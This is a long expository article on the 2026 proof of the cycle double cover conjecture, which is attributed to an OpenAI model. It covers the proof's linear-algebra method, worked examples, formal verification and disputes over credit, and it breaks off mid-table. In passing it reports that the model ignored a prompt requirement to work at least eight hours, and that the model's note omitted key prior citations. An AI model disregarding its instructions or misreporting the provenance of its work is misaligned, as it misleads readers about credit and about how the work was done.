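Let x, y and z be the labels at some vertex. Since x + y + z = 0 and every vector is its own negative, z = x + y. The three labels are all different, because if two were equal, they would cancel and the third would be 0.

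The rest of the proof needs the flow but never mentions bridges.

### Two vectors on every edge

The proof looks for labels of the following kind.

> **Pair-labelling lemma.** Suppose that each edge of a loopless cubic graph is labelled with a pair of different three-bit vectors, and that any vector appearing at a vertex is in exactly two of the three pairs there. Then the graph has a cycle double cover.

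These labels are an edge-bicolouring, as described earlier, with the eight vectors as colours. For any given vector, each vertex has either two or none of the edges whose pair contains that vector, so those edges form separate cycles. Every edge has exactly two vectors, so the cycles for all eight vectors together form the double cover.

Each vector contributes one even subgraph, so the result is an 8-cycle double cover.

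### Pairs that fit around one vertex

Put the edges at a vertex v in some order, e₁, e₂, e₃, and let x, y and z = x + y be their labels. For any three-bit vector t, we can give the edges these pairs:

- e₁ gets {t, t + x}
- e₂ gets {t + x, t + z}
- e₃ gets {t, t + z}

The vectors t, t + x and t + z are distinct, and each occurs in two of the pairs. The other five vectors occur in none, so the condition of the lemma holds at v for every t. The two vectors in each pair also add up to the edge's label. For e₂, for example, (t + x) + (t + z) = x + z = y.

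Kintali pictures this as a triangle with corners t, t + x and t + z, whose sides belong to the three edges. Changing t shifts all three corners by the same amount and leaves the sum of the two corners on each side unchanged, so each vertex has eight such triangles, one for each t. No other pairs with the right sums satisfy the lemma's condition. The three pairs have six places, and each vector that occurs must fill exactly two of them, so only three vectors occur. Three different pairs of these vectors must be the sides of a triangle. Reordering the edges gives the same eight triangles with different values of t.

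It is convenient to write all three pairs in the same form,

{t + g, t + g + f(e)},

where the *offset* g is 0 for e₁, x for e₂ and 0 for e₃. For e₂ this gives t + x and t + x + y, which is t + z, as it should be. The offset depends on both the vertex and the edge, so we write it as g(v,e). The flow and the order of the edges at v determine it, but the choice of t does not affect it.

### Making the two ends agree

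Each vertex v has its own vector tᵥ. An edge e from u to v therefore receives one pair from u and another from v:

{tᵤ + g(u,e), tᵤ + g(u,e) + f(e)} and {tᵥ + g(v,e), tᵥ + g(v,e) + f(e)}.

Both pairs have the sum f(e). Two pairs {A, A + p} and {B, B + p} are equal exactly when A = B or A = B + p, which means that A + B is 0 or p. Let

dₑ = g(u,e) + g(v,e)

be the sum of the two offsets of e. The pairs from u and v then agree exactly when tᵤ + tᵥ + dₑ is either 0 or f(e). With a bit εₑ to record which of these it is, the condition becomes

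**tᵤ + tᵥ + εₑ f(e) = dₑ.**

Each edge has one such equation. The vectors f(e) and dₑ are known, and the unknowns are a vector tᵥ for each vertex and a bit εₑ for each edge. If some choice of the unknowns satisfies all the equations, every edge has a single pair that fits at both ends, and the lemma gives a double cover.

Each vector equation consists of three equations in bits, one for each position. A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges, so there are 9n/2 equations in bits. There are also 9n/2 unknown bits, 3n in the vectors tᵥ and 3n/2 among the εₑ. This means there are as many choices of the unknowns as possible right-hand sides. But adding the same vector to every tᵥ leaves all the left-hand sides unchanged, so different choices give the same left-hand sides, and some right-hand sides have no solution. The proof therefore has to use how the offsets determine dₑ.

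### The calculation for K4

Let a = 100, b = 010 and c = 001. Give the edges of K4 the flow that came from three spanning trees, with the bits in reverse order, and put the edges at each vertex in this order:

- at vertex 1: 12, 13, 14
- at vertex 2: 12, 23, 24
- at vertex 3: 13, 23, 34
- at vertex 4: 14, 24, 34

Only the second edge in each list can have a nonzero offset, and this offset is the label of the first edge. For example, edge 23 is second at vertex 2, where the first edge has label a, and at vertex 3, where the first edge has label b. Its offsets are therefore a and b, and dₑ = a + b.

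| Edge | Label f(e) | Offset at lower-numbered end | Offset at higher-numbered end | dₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | b | a | 0 | a |
| 14 | a + b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | c | a | b | a + b |
| 24 | a + c | 0 | a + b | a + b |
| 34 | b + c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Start with t₁ = 0. The equation for 12 leaves 0 and a as possible values of t₂, and the equation for 13 leaves a and a + b for t₃. By the equation for 23, t₂ + t₃ must be a + b or a + b + c. The only combination that works is t₂ = 0 and t₃ = a + b. The equation for 14 leaves 0 and a + b for t₄, and the equation for 24 rules out 0. So the solution is

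t₁ = t₂ = 0, t₃ = t₄ = a + b,

which also satisfies the equation for 34. The bit εₑ is 1 on 13 and 14 and 0 on the other edges.

Vertex 1 gives its edges the pairs {0, a}, {a, a + b} and {0, a + b}. Vertex 3 gives 13 the vectors a + b and a + b + b = a, which is the same pair in the opposite order, as ε = 1 indicates. The complete list of pairs is:

| Edge | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
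| Pair | {0, a} | {a, a + b} | {0, a + b} | {a, a + c} | {0, a + c} | {a + b, a + c} |

The vector 0 occurs on edges 12, 14 and 24, which form the triangle 124. In the same way, a gives the triangle 123, a + b gives 134 and a + c gives 234. The other four vectors do not occur, so the result is the double cover by four triangles.

Starting with another value of t₁ adds that value to all four vectors, so the system has exactly eight solutions, which differ only in the names of the triangles. The other double cover of K4, by three cycles of length four, cannot come from this flow because the flow has six different labels and three names have only three different pairwise sums.

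### When equations in bits have no solution

For a general cubic graph, the proof does not construct a solution directly. It uses a fact about linear equations modulo 2:

> A system of linear equations in bits has a solution unless some of its equations add up to 0 = 1.

If some equations add up to 0 = 1, no values can satisfy all of them. To prove the converse, we eliminate the unknowns one at a time. We choose an unknown and an equation that contains it, then add that equation to every other equation that contains the unknown. The unknown cancels from those equations because 1 + 1 = 0. We then set the chosen equation aside. Any solution of the remaining equations extends to the whole system, because the equation we set aside determines the value of the eliminated unknown.

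We repeat this until no unknowns are left in the remaining equations. Each of these is now 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, and each is a sum of some of the original equations. If none is 0 = 1, we can go back through the equations we set aside, in reverse order, and find a value for every unknown. We can give the value 0 to any unknown that disappeared without being eliminated.

We still have to show that the equations for tᵥ and εₑ never add up to 0 = 1. Suppose we select some of the equations in bits so that all the unknowns cancel when we add them. For each edge e, let rₑ be the three-bit vector recording which of the edge's three equations we selected. For example, if we selected the first and third, then rₑ = 101. Kintali calls these vectors *testers*.

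The *dot product* r·s of two three-bit vectors is 1 if they have a 1 in common in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. It distributes over addition, so r·(s + s′) = r·s + r·s′. Adding up the selected equations for e gives

rₑ·tᵤ + rₑ·tᵥ + εₑ (rₑ·f(e)) = rₑ·dₑ.

Now add these equations for all the edges. The unknown εₑ occurs only in the equation for e, so it cancels exactly when

rₑ·f(e) = 0.

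The vector tᵥ appears in the equations for the three edges at v. Its total contribution is the dot product of tᵥ with the sum of those edges' testers, so all three bits of tᵥ cancel exactly when that sum is 0.

After the cancellation, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is the sum of rₑ·dₑ over all edges. The system therefore has a solution if this sum is 0 for every choice of testers that satisfies both conditions.

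### The parity identity

Because dₑ is the sum of the offsets at the two ends of e, rₑ·dₑ splits into one term for each end. Grouping these terms by vertex gives a separate contribution from each vertex.

At a vertex v, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the testers of the edges e₁, e₂ and e₃. The offsets are 0, x and 0, so the contribution of v is

λ = r₁·0 + r₂·x + r₃·0 = r₂·x.

The main step of the proof is that λ depends only on how many of the testers are nonzero:

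> λ is 1 if an odd number of r₁, r₂ and r₃ are nonzero, and 0 if an even number are.

The two cancellation conditions give

r₁·x = 0, r₂·y = 0, r₃·z = 0, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 0.

Replace r₃ with r₁ + r₂ and z with x + y in the third equation. This gives

0 = r₁·x + r₁·y + r₂·x + r₂·y = r₁·y + r₂·x,

so r₁·y = r₂·x = λ.

**If λ = 1**, then r₁·y = 1 and r₂·x = 1, so r₁ and r₂ are nonzero. Also, r₃·x = r₁·x + r₂·x = 0 + 1 = 1, so r₃ is nonzero. The number of nonzero testers is therefore three, which is odd.

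**If λ = 0**, then r₁ and r₂ are both *orthogonal* to (have dot product 0 with) x and y, and so is their sum r₃. All three testers are therefore also orthogonal to z = x + y.

This step requires vectors with exactly three bits, because then only one nonzero vector is orthogonal to all three labels x, y and x + y at v. Each nonzero vector is orthogonal to exactly four of the eight vectors, since changing a bit where it has a 1 changes the dot product. Let N be the number of vectors orthogonal to both x and y. Then 4 − N are orthogonal only to x and 4 − N only to y, which leaves N that are orthogonal to neither. A vector is orthogonal to x + y exactly when it is orthogonal to both x and y or to neither, so 2N = 4 and N = 2. One of these two vectors is 0, so exactly one is nonzero.

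Each of the three testers is either 0 or this vector n. They add up to 0, so either two of them equal n or none do. The number of nonzero testers is therefore even, which completes the proof of the identity.

With four bits, three nonzero vectors would be orthogonal to both x and y. These three sum to 0, so all three testers could be nonzero with λ = 0, and the identity would fail.

### Every edge has two ends

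Counting the edges with nonzero testers at each vertex and adding the counts gives an even total, because the total includes each such edge twice, once for each end. By the identity, the sum of all the right-hand sides has the same parity as this total, so the right-hand sides add up to 0.

No combination of the equations gives 0 = 1, so the system has a solution in vectors tᵥ and bits εₑ. With these values, each edge gets the same pair at both ends and the pairs satisfy the condition of the lemma, so G has a cycle double cover. Every bridgeless graph then has one too, by the reduction to cubic graphs.

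The calculation for K4 shows how the identity works. The following testers satisfy both cancellation conditions:

| Edge | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rₑ | 010 | 100 | 110 | 000 | 010 | 100 |

They select the second bit of the equations for 12 and 24, the first bit of those for 13 and 34, and both of these bits for 14. All the unknowns cancel. On the right-hand side, 13 contributes 100·100 = 1, 24 contributes 010·110 = 1 and every other edge contributes 0, so the selected equations add up to 0 = 0.

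The contributions by vertex are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Vertices 1 and 4 each have three nonzero testers, and vertices 2 and 3 each have two. These tester counts add up to ten, twice the number of edges with a nonzero tester.

If dₑ on the edge 24 were 0 instead of a + b, the same selection would give 0 = 1 and the system would have no solution. The offsets prevent this because their contributions always match the number of nonzero testers at each vertex.

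### A snark with two solutions

K4 has a three-edge-colouring, which gives a double cover without the new method. For the Petersen graph, we can use the earlier flow from labelling six pentagons with the vectors 000 to 101. The system now has 45 equations and 45 unknowns. If we follow the possible values around the outer pentagon, across the spokes and around the inner star, we find exactly 16 solutions. Adding the same vector to every tᵥ only renames the cycles, so the 16 solutions give two different double covers.

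One of them consists of the six pentagons. The other has only five cycles:

- 000: 0, 1, 2, 2′, 4′, 4
- 001: 0, 1, 1′, 4′, 4, 3, 2, 2′, 0′
- 010: 1, 2, 3, 3′, 1′
- 101: 3, 4, 0, 0′, 3′
- 111: 0′, 2′, 4′, 1′, 3′

The names of the two cycles through each edge add up to that edge's flow label. For example, the inner edge from 4′ to 1′ lies in the cycles named 001 and 111 and has label 110. The cycles have lengths 6, 9, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 30.

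The spokes at 2 and 4 have the same label. They have different pairs in the cover by pentagons, but both have the pair {000, 001} in the new cover.

### Other ways to write the proof

The presentations differ mainly in how they choose the offsets and show that the system has a solution. OpenAI treats the left-hand sides as a linear map and uses dual vector spaces to prove that the vectors dₑ lie in its image. Kintali's longer version instead uses elimination and testers, as above. Oum gives an edge at v the two vectors obtained by adding tᵥ to the labels of the other two edges, so no edge has a special role. The three vectors at v are then tᵥ + x, tᵥ + y and tᵥ + z, and tᵥ does not occur there. Oum also eliminates the bits εₑ first, which leaves two one-bit equations per edge, and then uses a standard fact about the column space of a matrix. Geelen chooses the offsets in cyclic order, so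 that all three edges at a vertex v have the same dot product δᵥ between tester and offset. An edge then contributes 1 to the sum exactly when the values of δ at its ends differ. Every such edge has a nonzero tester, and every vertex with δ = 0 meets an even number of edges with nonzero testers. The number of edges between the vertices with δ = 0 and those with δ = 1 is therefore even, so the right-hand sides again sum to 0.

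Hušek and Šámal shorten the last step further. The edges with nonzero testers form a graph in which zero, two or three edges meet at each vertex. A vertex contributes 1 exactly when three edges meet there. Every graph has an even number of vertices where an odd number of edges meet, so the contributions cancel.

### How the proof was checked

Mathematicians could check the two pages by hand, and several rewrote the argument within a month. Geelen's notes are dated 20 July and Oum's exposition 4 August. On the Matroid Union blog, Carmesin says without qualification that the proof is correct.

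Computers have also checked the proof. OpenAI's Lean formalization is in the cdc-lean repository, which Hušek and Šámal date to 9 July, the day before the announcement. Carmesin lists two independent formalizations in Lean 4, one by Krystal Guo of the core argument and another by Vaibhav Bajpai, Utku Okur and Carmesin.

A small program within Lean, called the *kernel*, checks that each proof follows from the stated axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this establishes the exact formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. The paper also warns that compiling a file and searching its text can miss hidden axioms that stand in for missing proofs. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and check which axioms the proof uses.

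In the formal cycle double cover theorem, the definition of a cycle must exclude a walk out along an edge and straight back. Otherwise the theorem would be trivial, because each edge could be covered twice by such a walk, and Lean would still accept the proof. The definitions must also allow parallel edges, and they must count repeated cycles separately because some graphs have no double cover without repetition.

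*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes another formalization by Theo, a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. Theo tests a new definition by trying to prove standard facts about it. Other agents translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original. Human experts then check the finished formalization against the paper.

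Theo's version of the cycle double cover proof has 5,713 lines. It takes three classical theorems as axioms: Fleischner's splitting lemma, the theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams on disjoint spanning trees, and Veblen's theorem that every even subgraph splits into cycles. Oum's exposition also assumes the first two without proof.

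## Which ideas were old, which was new, and who was credited

OpenAI's proof uses no results published after Jaeger's 1985 survey, and the theorem it relies on most, the existence of a three-bit flow, dates from 1975. Mathematicians had therefore known the earlier results it needs for about forty years, but they lacked a way to make the names at the two ends of every edge agree when the flow is arbitrary.

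### Where the ingredients come from

The reduction to cubic graphs has no clear first author. OpenAI cites Jaeger's survey for it, Oum refers the reader to Zhang, and Geelen calls it well known. The reduction needs no deep theorem. Kintali replaces every vertex with a small cycle, much as Ellingham and Zha did for embeddings, and checks directly that this creates no bridges. Any cycle through an old edge becomes a cycle in the new graph by going part of the way round each new cycle it meets.

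OpenAI names both Kilpatrick and Jaeger for the three-bit flow, and also cites Tutte's 1954 theorem that only the size of the group matters. Some of the mathematicians give less complete accounts. Geelen credits only Jaeger, and Kintali and Carmesin start from Seymour's later 6-flow theorem.

OpenAI credits Szekeres with the double cover that comes from a three-edge-colouring, but Tutte had it 24 years earlier, in his 1949 paper on surfaces. OpenAI's last reference is Tutte's 1987 letter to Fleischner, in which he describes that paper.

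Hušek and Šámal note that the technique of using a flow to give each edge two names also goes back to the 1949 paper. OpenAI gives no source for the technique.

The bit εₑ, which records whether the two names swap places along an edge, was familiar from the study of graphs on surfaces. Hušek and Šámal cite a textbook by Bojan Mohar and Carsten Thomassen for this way of describing an embedding.

The remaining tools are older. The test for whether equations in bits have a solution is ordinary elimination, and Oum proves the corresponding fact about matrices in a few lines. Graph theorists were treating sets of edges as vectors of bits by 1937, when Saunders Mac Lane used this method to characterize planar graphs. He showed that a graph is planar exactly when some collection of its even subgraphs uses no edge more than twice and produces all the other even subgraphs by symmetric differences.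 The parity count at the end of the 2026 proof goes back to Leonhard Euler's 1736 paper on the bridges of Königsberg.

### The right-hand side of the equations

Hušek and Šámal locate the "key novelty" in the right-hand side of the linear equations. It is easiest to see in the symmetric form of the proof, where a vertex v gives each of its edges two names by adding tᵥ to the labels of the other two edges there. Let e be an edge from u to v. Let p be the label of one of the other edges at u, and q the label of one of the other edges at v. The two ends agree on the names of e exactly when

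tᵤ + tᵥ + εₑ f(e) = p + q

for some choice of the bit εₑ.

In a two-bit flow on a cubic graph, the labels at every vertex are 01, 10 and 11. An edge labelled 01 therefore meets edges labelled 10 and 11 at each end, so we can choose p = q = 10. The same works for the other two labels, so every right-hand side is 00. Setting every tᵥ to 00 and every εₑ to 0 solves the system and gives the three unions of two colour classes.

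With three bits, seven triples of labels can occur at a vertex, and each label belongs to three of them. In the flow on the Petersen graph that came from six pentagons, the spoke from 2 to 2′ has the label 001. The other labels are 010 and 011 at vertex 2, but 110 and 111 at vertex 2′. If both vertices had t = 000, the spoke would get these two different pairs as names from its two ends. The right-hand side is then 100 or 101, depending on the choice of p and q, and the bit εₑ cannot cancel either value because it can only add 001.

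The vectors at 2 and 2′ must therefore differ by 100 or 101. In the cover by pentagons they are 001 and 100, which differ by 101. At vertex 2, the spoke gets the names 001 + 010 = 011 and 001 + 011 = 010. It gets the same two names at vertex 2′, since 100 + 110 = 010 and 100 + 111 = 011.

For any flow on a snark, setting every tᵥ to zero fails for at least one edge. Otherwise every edge would meet the same triple of labels at both ends. Since a snark is connected, all its vertices would then have that triple, and the flow would be a three-edge-colouring, which a snark does not have.

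Equations with a nonzero right-hand side may have no solution. The solution is obvious in the two-bit case, but in the three-bit case its existence has to be proved. Hušek and Šámal call the existence question the hard part, and Kintali describes the new step as a theorem that compatible names always exist. The two descriptions are consistent. The nonzero right-hand side allows the problem to be stated for snarks, and the parity identity solves it.

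### Ten references and a missing eleventh

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, gave the fullest early assessment of the proof. The Decoder quotes him as saying that it is "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". He also traces its main ideas back to at least the 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and criticizes OpenAI for not mentioning that paper. A reader of OpenAI's note alone might conclude that the model had invented the whole strategy.

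The note has ten references. Four are for the people it credits with posing the problem: Tutte's letter and the papers by Itai and Rodeh, Szekeres, and Seymour. Jaeger's survey provides background and the reduction to cubic graphs. Kilpatrick's thesis, Jaeger's 1976 paper and Tutte's 1954 paper provide the flow. The other two are for the theorem of Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang, which the note lists as a partial result, and Seymour's 6-flow theorem, which it cites only as a result the proof does not need.

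These references show who asked the question and where the flow comes from, but not that anyone had already used the flow to make cycle covers. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger had used it to cover every edge four times. Bloom is right that the note should have cited their paper, which is easy to find because the Open Problem Garden lists it on its page about the conjecture.

It is less clear that the main ideas come from the 1983 paper. No selection from the seven even subgraphs of its construction can double cover a snark, so the 2026 proof has to use the same flow differently. Hušek and Šámal, who had worked for years on turning flows into covers, trace the method to Tutte's 1949 paper. They do not cite the 1983 paper, and neither does Geelen, who cites only Jaeger and OpenAI. OpenAI does not cite Tutte's 1949 paper. Mathematically, this is the larger omission, because Tutte's correspondence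 between two-bit flows and double covers is a special case of the same equations.

The ten references are probably not a complete list of the note's sources. Tutte's letter was private, so whoever added it must have read about it in a later work or heard about it from someone. Of the other nine references, only the paper by Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang is later than the letter.

Bloom describes missing citations as a frequent fault of AI-generated proofs and papers. Credit had already been an issue a month earlier, after an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, listed crediting ideas among the mathematical norms that the result challenged.

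Sources differ on whom to credit for the new proof. OpenAI signed the note as a company. The note's statement on AI use attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. It names no individual, not even the author of the prompt. Oum credits the proof to GPT 5.6, while Geelen, Carmesin, and Hušek and Šámal credit OpenAI. Hušek and Šámal also list which of their observations reformulate OpenAI's argument and which results are their own. Kintali's introduction presents the theorem about compatible names as the paper's main new result, although the system of equations is the same as OpenAI's.

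### What the prompt reveals about the model's route

Bloom doubts that the model came up with the solution on its own, because such models usually start by searching for all the related papers and reading them. OpenAI's published prompt provides some evidence about this, but not enough to settle it.

The prompt contains the conjecture and an instruction to assume that a complete proof exists. It allows up to 64 agents at once, which are to begin with very different approaches. "Flow formulations" is the seventh of eleven items in a list that also includes structural inductions, transition systems and embeddings. The prompt does not mention three-bit vectors, the eight-flow theorem or any particular paper. If this is all the model received, no person told it which strategy to use.

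Other instructions told the coordinating agent how to manage the search. It was to keep most of the other agents from learning which approach was currently favoured, so that they would not all converge on it. It was to mark a route as blocked if the route depended on an unproved lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, and to reopen it only for a new mechanism. It was also to reject any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" was routine. The proof depends on such a statement: that the names can agree along all the edges at once. But most approaches to the conjecture have to fit local pieces together, so the warning is weak evidence that whoever wrote it had flows in mind.

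The prompt permitted web searches for mathematical background and standard named theorems, but prohibited searches for a solution to the conjecture. The model could have looked up the 1983 theorem without breaking this rule. It might not have needed to search, since a language model can also reproduce what it learned from papers in its training data. The instructions also do not prove what the model did. The prompt required it to spend at least eight hours before even considering returning, but it returned a proof in just under one hour.

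A log of the searches and of the agents' reasoning would be much better evidence. OpenAI provided something closer to this for ten later mathematical results, which it announced around the beginning of August 2026. According to Willison (2026), the release included a model's reconstruction of how the work came together, but the reasoning it was based on was not published.

Mathematicians cite earlier work so that readers can see what is new, even when they found their own proof without it. Whether the note should have cited the 1983 paper therefore does not depend on whether its proof was found independently. OpenAI could have added references after the run, since the restrictions on searching did not apply to the people who published the note.

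The run took just under an hour, but it used 64 agents, which amounts to nearly 64 hours of agent time. That figure covers only the successful run. Bloom points out that AI companies are attacking many open problems at once and reporting only the successes, so the time for one success does not include the effort spent on failures.

### Why nobody found it earlier

Noga Alon, who helped prove the 5m/3 bound on short cycle covers, told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short and that the conjecture had received considerable attention. The delay in finding a proof was therefore not due to a lack of interest.

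Bloom suspects that mathematicians would have tried the natural labelling, seen the linear algebra fail and given up, while the model kept trying small variations. One candidate for that labelling gives every edge e at v the pair {tᵥ, tᵥ + f(e)}. The equations for agreement then have zero on the right-hand side, and setting every tᵥ to 000 solves them. But this solution puts the vector 000 on all three edges at every vertex, and an even subgraph cannot contain three edges at a vertex.

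The labelling in OpenAI's proof differs from this one at one edge per vertex. The proof adds the label of the first edge to both names of the second, so that every vector occurs on two edges or none. This fixes every vertex but makes the right-hand sides nonzero, so the obvious solution no longer works.

At that point there was good reason to expect failure. The system has as many equations as unknown bits, and its solutions come in groups of eight, so at most one in eight of the possible right-hand sides has a solution. For the flow on the Petersen graph, the system has 16 solutions, so the fraction is one in sixteen. Someone who did not know the parity identity would have had little reason to think that the right-hand sides in the proof always have a solution.

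This makes Bloom's explanation plausible, but it is still a guess about what people would have done. A few calculations on small snarks might instead have encouraged someone to look for a proof, since the system has a solution for every three-bit flow on every bridgeless cubic graph and each test would have succeeded.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a different explanation. Once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so it stays unsolved and the reputation grows. The prompt gives this explanation some support. Sutherland describes most of it as scaffolding to get the model to put in the necessary effort, and Scientific American reports that language models often avoid open problems by citing people's failed attempts. The prompt instructed the model to assume that a proof exists, which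 removed that reason for not trying.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University suggests that people made limited progress on the unit distance conjecture because they believed it, though it turned out to be false. The parallel is imperfect because most people who worked on double covers were trying to prove a true statement, so if a belief held them back, it was that a proof would have to be difficult.

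People kept trying to prove the conjecture despite its reputation. On 2 February 2012, Souza announced a polynomial-time algorithm for finding double covers, then withdrew the paper five days later. Clarke posted a proof in January 2014 and withdrew it in April. Specialists were still publishing on smallest counterexamples and singular edges in the year before the 2026 proof appeared. Neither Souza nor Clarke started from a three-bit flow, nor did Fischer in 2023, so the starting point may matter more than the number of attempts.

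Specialists put much of their effort into the structure of snarks and into statements stronger than the conjecture. They had good reasons for both, but the Petersen graph repeatedly gave counterexamples to the stronger statements, and each counterexample made double covers look more delicate than they are. The 2026 proof doesn't depend on the structure of snarks or on the stronger statements.

In the closest earlier work on flows, from 2019, Hušek and Šámal also sought a stronger result. They tried to convert flows edge by edge into covers whose cycles have directions, but found a flow modulo 5 on K3,3 for which this fails. For cubic graphs, the conversion always works if the flow uses three-bit vectors and the cycles don't need directions. Bloom's explanation fits their experience only in part, because rather than giving up after the failure, they proposed a narrower version that kept the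 directions.

Bloom thinks the double cover and unit distance conjectures were much easier than people had expected, and that AI systems will settle more problems of this kind. But Bloom expects such problems to be only a small proportion of open problems, and says nobody can tell in advance which ones they are.

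## What follows from the proof and where its method stops

Some earlier theorems applied only to graphs that have a cycle double cover. The July 2026 proof showed that every bridgeless graph has one, so these theorems now hold for bridgeless graphs without that assumption. Several stronger conjectures remain open, and Hušek and Šámal's study of the equations behind the proof helps explain why its method does not prove them.

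### Theorems that no longer need the conjecture

The 2026 proof shows that every bridgeless cubic graph has an 8-cycle double cover. The same bound holds for all bridgeless graphs, because contracting the small cycles in Kintali's reduction to cubic graphs keeps every even subgraph even.

This does not limit the number of cycles, because one even subgraph can split into many. In a *simple* cubic graph, which has no parallel edges, every cycle has at least three edges. If the graph has n vertices, the cycles of a double cover have total length 3n, so there are at most n of them. Adrian Bondy conjectured that every simple 2-connected cubic graph except K4 has a double cover with at most n/2 cycles. K4 is an exception because two cycles would both have to contain all six edges, which is impossible. Hong-Jian Lai, Xingxing Yu and Cun-Quan Zhang proved in 1994 that Bondy's conjecture is true of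 every such graph that has a double cover. Oum points out that the 2026 proof removes that condition. For the Petersen graph the bound is five, so the covers by five cycles meet it, but the cover by six pentagons does not.

Ury Jamshy and Michael Tarsi showed in 1989 that the conjecture for graphs implies a more general statement about *binary matroids*. We can describe a binary matroid by a finite list of bit vectors, called its *elements*. The matroid depends only on which sets of elements add up to zero. In the matroid of a graph, the element for an edge from u to v has a 1 in positions u and v and 0s elsewhere, so the zero-sum sets are the even subgraphs. An element that belongs to no zero-sum set is a *coloop*, the counterpart of a bridge. A double cover is a list of zero-sum sets in which every element occurs exactly twice.

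Some binary matroids without coloops have no double cover. The standard example is F₇*, the dual of the Fano matroid. Its seven elements correspond to the nonzero three-bit vectors, and each nonempty zero-sum set consists of the four elements whose vectors have dot product 1 with some fixed nonzero vector. The seven even subgraphs of a three-bit flow are defined in the same way. A double cover would cover each of the seven elements twice, so the sizes of its sets would add up to 14, which is impossible because each set has four elements. Jamshy and Tarsi's theorem, now unconditional, states that a binary matroid without coloops has a double cover if deleting and contracting elements never produces F₇*.

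The bound of eight does not extend to these matroids. The cuts of the complete graph Kₙ with n vertices are the zero-sum sets of a matroid that meets Jamshy and Tarsi's conditions. The n cuts that each separate one vertex from the rest cover every edge twice. Oum cites a theorem of Linial, Meshulam and Tarsi that any such cover needs at least n cuts when n is at least 5.

### Every named cover solves the equations

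Hušek and Šámal proved that, for any cubic graph and any number of bits k, the system of equations accounts for every double cover by even subgraphs named with k-bit vectors. Each nowhere-zero k-bit flow, together with a solution of its system, gives such a cover, and each such cover comes from exactly one flow and one solution.

As before, the sum of the two names on each edge recovers the flow. In the symmetric form of the proof, each of the three names at a vertex v is tᵥ plus one of the labels there. The labels add up to zero, so the names also determine tᵥ, which is their sum. The equations then determine the bits εₑ.

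With three bits, the method can therefore find every double cover whose cycles can be named with eight vectors so that cycles sharing an edge get different names. Some covers need more names. Hušek and Šámal obtain examples by drawing complete graphs on surfaces so that every face is a triangle. For K9, putting a vertex in each triangle and joining the vertices of neighbouring triangles gives a cubic graph with 24 vertices. It has a double cover by nine cycles of length eight, one around each vertex of K9. Any two of these cycles share an edge, so they need nine different names, and eight vectors are not enough. In a simple cubic graph with n vertices, log₂ n bits, rounded up, are always enough to name the cycles of a double cover, because it has at most n cycles.

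### Counting double covers

The correspondence also gives lower bounds on the number of covers. DeVos, Langhede, Mohar and Šámal showed that every 3-connected cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2−1) nowhere-zero three-bit flows. Each flow has at least eight solutions, so such a graph has at least 2^(n/2+2) named covers by eight even subgraphs.

Many of these may consist of the same cycles under different names. To bound the repetition, take a cover with c cycles and name them while moving through the graph along a spanning tree. The three cycles at the first vertex have at most 8 × 7 × 6 possible namings. Each later vertex shares two of its cycles with a neighbour already visited, so at most one cycle there is new, and it has at most six possible names. The cover therefore has at most a constant times 6ᶜ namings. If the graph has girth g, then c is at most 3n/g, and the number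 of different covers is at least a constant times

2^(n/2 − (3n/g) log₂ 6).

Earlier work had shown that a smallest counterexample must have large girth. But for 3-connected cubic graphs of girth at least 16, the number of double covers grows at least exponentially with the number of vertices.

The count of flows was not yet published in July 2026, but Hušek and Šámal also give a weaker count with a short proof. In any nowhere-zero three-bit flow, the least common label z occurs on at most one seventh of the edges. Adding z to the labels along an even subgraph that avoids those edges never produces 000, so it gives another nowhere-zero flow. There are enough such subgraphs to give about 2^(2n/7) flows. With this weaker count, the exponential bound holds for girth at least 28.

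Hušek and Šámal conjecture that their lower bound of 2^(n/2−1) double covers, for graphs with a three-edge-colouring, holds for every 2-connected cubic graph. The conjecture remains open for snarks, whose girth can be as small as five.

### Why more bits do not help

The three-bit system has a solution for every flow. One might hope that longer vectors would give more freedom, but the equations then become harder to satisfy. Hušek and Šámal proved the following criterion:

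> A bridgeless cubic graph is planar exactly when the system has a solution for every nowhere-zero five-bit flow.

For graphs with a three-edge-colouring, four bits are enough for the test.

If the graph is planar, the face colours corresponding to a flow can serve as names, so a solution exists for any number of bits.

If the graph is not planar, it contains a subdivision of K3,3 or K5 by Kuratowski's theorem. A cubic graph cannot contain a subdivided K5, because four edges meet at each vertex of K5, so the graph contains a subdivided K3,3. Let a, s and t be the vertices in one group of this K3,3 and 1, 2 and 3 those in the other. Start with any nowhere-zero flow on the whole graph and add two bits to every label. The first new bit is 1 along the cycle a-1-s-3, and the second is 1 along the cycle a-2-s-3. The new labels still balance at every vertex, and none is zero.

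To show that this flow has no solution, we choose testers as in the proof. They are zero in all the old bits, and their new bits are as follows:

| Edge | a1 | a2 | a3 | s1 | s2 | s3 | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bits of the label | 10 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| New bits of the tester | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

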